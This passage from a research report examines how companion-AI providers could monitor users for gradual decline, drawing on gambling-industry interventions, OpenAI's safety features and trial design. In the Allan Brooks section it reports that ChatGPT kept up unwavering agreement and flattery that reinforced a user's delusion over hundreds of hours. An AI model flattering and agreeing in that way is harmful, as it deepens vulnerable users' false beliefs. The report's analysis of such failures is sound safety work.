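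Most users probably want their chat histories kept when a provider changes owners, but they don't need a hidden risk score kept too. The provider could promise at the start to delete all inferred scores before any sale, or encrypt them with a key that only the user holds. Encryption is safer, because a bankrupt company may ask a court to release it from its promises.

Companies may also be tempted to use monitoring data for advertising, since a person's low mood could help them decide what to sell that person and when. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. A company could also use dependence scores to find the users who would pay most to keep talking. A monitoring system should therefore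 store its scores where the advertising and product teams can't access them.

Lawsuits can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case that had nothing to do with the users. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. Monitoring records could also become evidence in a case about harm to a user. A grieving family might learn from them that the company saw the user's decline and did nothing, but the prospect of such a case also gives companies a reason not to measure decline.

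### Whether the law should require monitoring

The best argument for requiring providers to monitor use is that they may be the only ones who can see the whole change. In Megan Garcia's account, her son's parents and therapist each saw part of his decline, while the company had the conversations. A provider that analyses use to make its product more engaging can hardly claim that checking the same records for harm is too intrusive. Voluntary monitoring will also miss people who don't realise they are unwell, and companies that fear lawsuits may choose not to look. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that China's measures identify vulnerable groups too crudely and should take mental state into account. To do that, a provider would have to learn something about each user's mental state.

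However, nobody has yet validated a monitor that could fulfil such a duty. If the law required a monitor as accurate as the restlessness chart, it would produce 38 false warnings for every true one at a 1% rate of deterioration. Each warning would be a sensitive record that a company could leak, sell or have to produce in court. Some people confide in a companion because it isn't a doctor, an employer or a parent, and they may stop if they know it assesses them. A company that fears punishment for missed cases would also tend to collect more data and send more alerts than users want.

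At present the objections are stronger for monitoring individuals and hardly apply to monitoring the product. The law could already require large providers to measure dependence, social contact and mood in samples of consenting users, test major updates on random groups, and publish the results with differential privacy. According to Geopolitechs, China's final measures move in a similar direction, shifting the focus from high-risk users to high-risk services. Crisis detection doesn't require a months-long record, so it can continue for everyone. Long-term monitoring of individuals should remain voluntary unless trials show that it helps people enough to justify requiring it, and the law should ban selling the scores or using them for advertising.

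## Responding to an alert and testing whether monitoring helps

An alert about Dana is useful only if it leads to a response that helps her. No randomised trial seems to have tested such responses among companion AI users. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own chatbot and from online gambling, where companies monitor customers' accounts for signs of harm and researchers have tested the effects of contacting customers.

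### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 contained many warning signs, but nobody acted on them. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him abandon that belief.

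Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the transcripts through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

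Those percentages would mean more with a comparison group, because a chatbot may also agree with most of what contented users write. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the company had tools that could detect the problem, but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support team are better evidence of a failure to respond, because he described the harm himself and no classifier had to detect it. He wrote that the experience had a severe psychological impact on him and offered to share the transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He then asked the team to pass his case to safety or legal staff, and received a general message about chatbot errors. A third, more detailed report did not get a better response.

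OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress. But those improvements would not help a support team recognise a serious report. Adler recommends staffing support teams properly, using the existing classifiers and encouraging people in very long chats to start new ones. Before a companion provider starts monitoring, it should also send test alerts through the whole system to check that they reach someone who can act on them.

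### What gambling companies have to do

British regulation of online gambling already requires detection, response and evaluation. Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), companies must monitor every account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator, including spending, time spent gambling and what customers tell them. Their response must match the number and strength of the signs. When the signs are strong, they must stop marketing to the customer and take automated action. A person must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision.

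Even with these rules, gambling companies often respond late or not at all. The Gambling Commission describes a company that contacted a customer after their deposits triggered an alert, then decided to do nothing more. The customer lost another £17,900 within 24 hours. In a survey of 139 Dutch people in treatment for gambling problems, 68% said that no gambling company had ever approached them personally, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator says operator interventions rarely effective*. That figure may exaggerate the problem, since people helped by an early approach are less likely to need treatment.

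Counting responses doesn't show whether they work. British gambling companies reported 13.3 million customer interactions in the year to 2025, only 6% of them direct, but the Gambling Commission does not yet collect data on their quality or effect. A companion provider could likewise send millions of break reminders without helping anyone.

Gambling companies can also detect harm more easily, because losing too much money is itself a harm and the account records losses exactly. Dana's 82-minute sessions are at most an indirect sign that something is wrong.

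### A ladder of responses

In the earlier example of a million users, there were 38 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, a provider can't justify a drastic response to a weak signal, so the ladder below starts with responses that do little harm if the alert is false. Its thresholds build on Dana's two-stage score, so they are also guesses.

| Response | Evidence needed | How it could backfire |
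|---|---|---|
| Change the companion's behaviour | One signal outside the user's normal range | A sudden loss of warmth distresses an attached user |
| Ask the user a question | A first-stage score of 4, or a 3 for mood or mentions of friends | The user ignores it or answers carelessly |
| Show the user their trend | A change that has lasted several weeks | The user feels ashamed or watched |
| Suggest human contact | Answers that confirm less contact or less control | The user feels rejected, or turns to someone who mistreats them |
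| Offer human review | A PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, or a rise of at least 6 points | Staff fall behind, or the user stops confiding in the app |
| Use crisis procedures | Signs of immediate danger, whatever the trend | Police or relatives make the situation worse |

If someone is in immediate danger, the provider should go straight to the response in the last row. For slow decline, the provider should escalate only when new evidence supports it, and return to a milder response when the user recovers or explains the change.

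### Changing the companion's behaviour

OpenAI has published some evidence that training can change how a chatbot responds to emotional reliance. It estimated that after an October 2025 update, replies that fell short of its guidelines on the subject were about 80% less common in real conversations. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes talking to AI easier.

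These results cover only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether users became less dependent. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is.

An abrupt change can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In February 2023, Replika suddenly blocked erotic roleplay with its companions, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The company restored the old behaviour for existing users the following month. Some users in Nguyen and colleagues' study were also distressed when a companion broke character.

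A provider should therefore keep the companion's name, memory and tone, and change only the replies that prolong use or discourage human contact. When Dana says she would rather stay home than go to a birthday party, the companion could ask who will be there before agreeing that a quiet evening sounds lovely. After she says good night, it should stop asking questions. These changes would suit almost every user, so a provider could make them for everyone, without an alert or the risk of singling out the wrong person.

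### Asking a question

Many people won't answer a question from the app, even if asking it seems harmless. Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner (2025), in *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers*, randomly assigned 1,825 customers of a Swedish gambling company to a voluntary self-test of 15 questions about gambling problems, a mandatory version of the test, or no message. Customers could skip the mandatory version with their browser's back button.

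| | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the test | 4.8% | 38.9% |
| Of those, spent under 3 seconds per question | 10% | 34% |
| Of those, answered 0 to every question | 27% | 46% |

Making the test mandatory brought in eight times as many answers, but more of them were careless. Neither version changed how much people gambled in the next four weeks. Neither drove customers away, which should reassure providers who worry about losing users by asking.

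Response rates this low would undermine a two-stage monitor. In the million-user example, if only 4.8% of flagged users answered the follow-up questions, the monitor would identify about 280 of the 10,000 deteriorating users. Dana might be more willing to answer than these customers, most of whom had no gambling problem. Still, a provider should measure the response rate before relying on it, and one short question is a better start than a full questionnaire.

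The app also has to be honest about why it is asking. Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale*, describes a US Justice Department filing about Character.AI chatbots that promised users confidentiality. One called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission. If Dana's companion had told her that, she would feel betrayed by a question based on months of monitoring.

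### Showing the trend

Showing people their own behaviour may help, but the best-known evidence from gambling is weak. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers*, compared 1,015 gamblers who received personalised feedback with 15,216 similar gamblers who did not. The feedback group later spent less time and money gambling. But the researchers did not assign the feedback at random, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. Auer also works for neccton, the company behind the feedback tool.

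General information seems to do less. Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026), in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, randomly assigned 18,981 new customers to a 49-second video about how casino games work, a three-question quiz on the same facts, or neither. At least 98% of customers finished the video or quiz when they had to do so before playing, while 7% finished the video when it was voluntary. Neither the video nor the quiz changed how much people gambled compared with the control group. So if a provider required users like Dana to watch a video about healthy AI use, nearly all of them could finish it without benefiting.

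Some feedback compares a person's use with other people's. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes a pop-up telling online gamblers who had played 1,000 games in a row that very few people do so. Sessions were shorter with this message than with a generic one. The same approach could mislead Dana, whose sessions may be unusual for her but ordinary among companion users. Telling a lonely person that hardly anyone else uses the app so much could also make them feel worse.

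It would be better to show Dana only her own figures. The app could tell her that her sessions have grown from about 27 minutes to 51 since the winter and that she mentions friends less often, then ask whether this matches how things are going. She might answer that her best friend has moved abroad, which the provider could not have learned from the figures.

### Human contact and human review

In the most encouraging gambling trial, Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, telephoned some of the customers who had lost the most money (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020, *Reaching Out to Big Losers*). The researchers matched 3,009 of the biggest losers in groups of three by sex, age and losses. In each group, one person was due to receive a call, one a letter and one nothing.

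The callers had training in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people find their own reasons to change. They asked customers to guess how much they had lost in the past year, offered to tell them the real figure and helped those who wanted to set limits. Calls lasted six minutes on average. Over the next 12 months, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the company's built-in advantage) changed as follows:

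| Contact | Change in expected losses |
|---|---|
| Telephone call | −30% |
| Letter | −13% |
| None | −7% |

The comparison with the control group suggests that the call accounted for about 23 percentage points of the 30% fall. Without that comparison, the company might have credited the call with all of it. The average effect across everyone a company tries to call may be smaller, because the published 12-month chart covers only groups in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff reached 633 of the 1,003 people they were meant to phone. If the rest behaved like the control group, the average effect across all 1,003 would be about 15 points.

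The result also covers only gambling with Norsk Tipping, so some customers may have moved their money to other sites. The trial did not establish whether customers became happier or less worried about debt. Still, the call worked better than the letter even though the letter contained much of the same information, which suggests that talking to a person helps.

A companion provider could afford to call flagged users only after a second stage of questions narrowed the list. In the million-user example, the monitor flags 264,200 people in three months. Six-minute calls to all of them would take about 26,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 50 staff over that period. If everyone answered the follow-up questions, 18,650 people would still be flagged, and four staff could call them. Calls about loneliness or depression would probably take longer than six minutes.

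The companion can easily suggest that Dana see a friend, but nobody knows whether such suggestions lead people to see their friends more. A specific suggestion is probably better than a general one. For example, if Dana has mentioned that her friend with the new flat invited her over, the companion can ask whether she has replied. It should not push her towards people she has described as cruel or controlling.

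### OpenAI's safety summaries and crisis procedures

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the clearest published example of a chatbot using earlier conversations for safety. That May, the company announced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, serious situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not treat them as general memory. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

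Someone might mention suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT on Monday and ask an apparently ordinary question about medication on Thursday. If ChatGPT has a note from Monday's conversation, it can recognise the risk, withhold dangerous details and direct the person to help. OpenAI tested this approach on difficult simulated conversations.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Across separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement in safe responses | 52% improvement |
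| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |

OpenAI does not say how often responses were safe before the change, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear. If the 39% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 83%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes therefore contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT too cautious with a user in later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

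Safety summaries cover acute risk and would not detect gradual dependence. OpenAI limits them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Nothing Dana writes between January and June would lead ChatGPT to create one. Their time limit would also make slow change hard to detect, unless the system kept a separate baseline. But the design shows that a company can carry a small amount of safety information between conversations without giving the model the full transcripts.

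OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT notifies a contact the user has chosen, who must be an adult and have accepted the role. Before the staff review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Any notification says only that self-harm came up in a concerning way, and does not include the chat.

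The feature protects privacy well, but few people may know about it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a journalist watched a colleague open a new account in September and saw no mention of the feature. When they asked ChatGPT about it in voice mode, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside said people in her peer support groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be reluctant to choose anyone.

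According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged conversations in context, and the company notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. That can be necessary, but an emergency response can also go badly wrong. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. A monitor did not prompt that call, but the case is a good reason never to send police because of a gradual trend.

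Character.AI and Replika appear not to have published comparable test results. Character.AI's internal risk scores show that the company assessed some users, but not whether it helped them.

### A trial of monitoring with response

To find out whether monitoring helps, a provider could randomly assign half of a group of consenting users to monitoring with the ladder of responses and half to the usual service. Everyone would keep the existing crisis protections. The trial should last 12 months, with outcomes measured at six and 12 months, because an early benefit may fade and slow harms take time to appear.

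Gambling companies have run such experiments during normal business. Norsk Tipping ran more than 20 on its website, and Arshad and colleagues used one of them. But the outcomes in the gambling trials came from the companies' own records. In a trial of companion AI, outside researchers should measure the outcomes and publish the results whatever they are. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

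| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Deterioration | Interviews about depression, daily functioning and social contact at the start, 6 months and 12 months |
| Lead time | Time from an alert to the first independent evidence of deterioration |
| False alerts per user-year | Alerts about users who did not deteriorate, divided by the total years of monitoring |
| Harms | The same questions for both groups about distress, loss of comfort, family conflict and unwanted contact |

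The interviewers should not know which group a person is in, and they should contact people directly so that those who leave the app stay in the study. They should not use the PHQ-8 as the main outcome, because the monitor uses it to identify who needs help. The main analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignored every alert.

The detector should also run silently for the control group. Its results would go to the outside researchers, who would not look at them until the trial ended. This raises an ethical problem, because the records might show that some people were getting worse without anyone acting. But nobody yet knows whether alerts do more good than harm, and participants would know about the arrangement before they agreed. Interviewers would still refer anyone in either group whom they found seriously unwell.

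### Why the detector's score can't be the outcome

A response can lower the detector's score without helping the user. In June, Dana scores 7 on the illustrative first stage, with 2 points for lower mood and 5 for changes in her sessions and how often she mentions friends. Suppose the app now ends her sessions at 30 minutes and asks about her friends every night, so that she mentions them nine times a week again. After four weeks of new data, her score falls to 2, even though she is as unhappy as before and may not have seen anyone. If she also started entering higher mood ratings to avoid more questions, the score could fall to 0.

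A successful response also makes the detector look less accurate. If an alert leads to help that keeps Dana well, a simple count will record the alert as a false alarm. The table shows this effect for two groups of 10,000 users. In each group, 5% would deteriorate over six months without help. The detector has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 90%, and the response prevents half of the cases the detector catches.

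| | Control group, silent alerts | Monitored group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Flagged users who deteriorate | 340 | 170 |
| Unflagged users who deteriorate | 160 | 160 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 68% | 52% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 26% | 13% |
| All users who deteriorate | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Half as many alerts appear correct in the monitored group because the response prevented harm. A harmful response would make more alerts appear correct. If the response prevented nothing and alerts frightened a tenth of the 950 wrongly flagged users into getting worse, the apparent positive predictive value would rise to 34%.

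The control group's silent alerts avoid this problem, so researchers should use them to measure accuracy. Here they include 950 false alerts over 5,000 user-years, or about one per user every five years. The control group also gives the fairest measure of lead time, since no response has delayed or prevented the decline. To measure it, researchers would need to question a random sample of the group every month. If a silent alert about someone like Dana came on 30 April and the monthly answers first showed deterioration in mid-June, the lead time would be about six weeks.

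### How many people the trial needs

The trial would need outcomes from about 2,150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deterioration from 5% to 3.3%. If only 40% completed it, roughly as in the year-long companion studies, it would have to enrol about 5,400 per group. The assumption that half of the detected cases would be prevented is also optimistic. If the benefit were as small as the average in trials of therapy feedback, the trial would need outcomes from about 11,600 people per group.

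The provider could first run a cheaper trial, monitoring all consenting participants and randomly deciding at each person's first alert whether to respond. In the example above, 26% of flagged users would deteriorate without a response and 13% with one, so the trial would need outcomes from only about 140 people per group. Researchers could use it to quickly compare two responses, a question from the app and a phone call, or to find out that neither works.

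The smaller trial could not show whether monitoring itself does harm, because everyone in it would be monitored. People who know they are monitored might confide less, or take the absence of an alert as proof that they are well. Even if a response helped in the smaller trial, the provider would still need the larger trial to find out whether users as a whole were better off.
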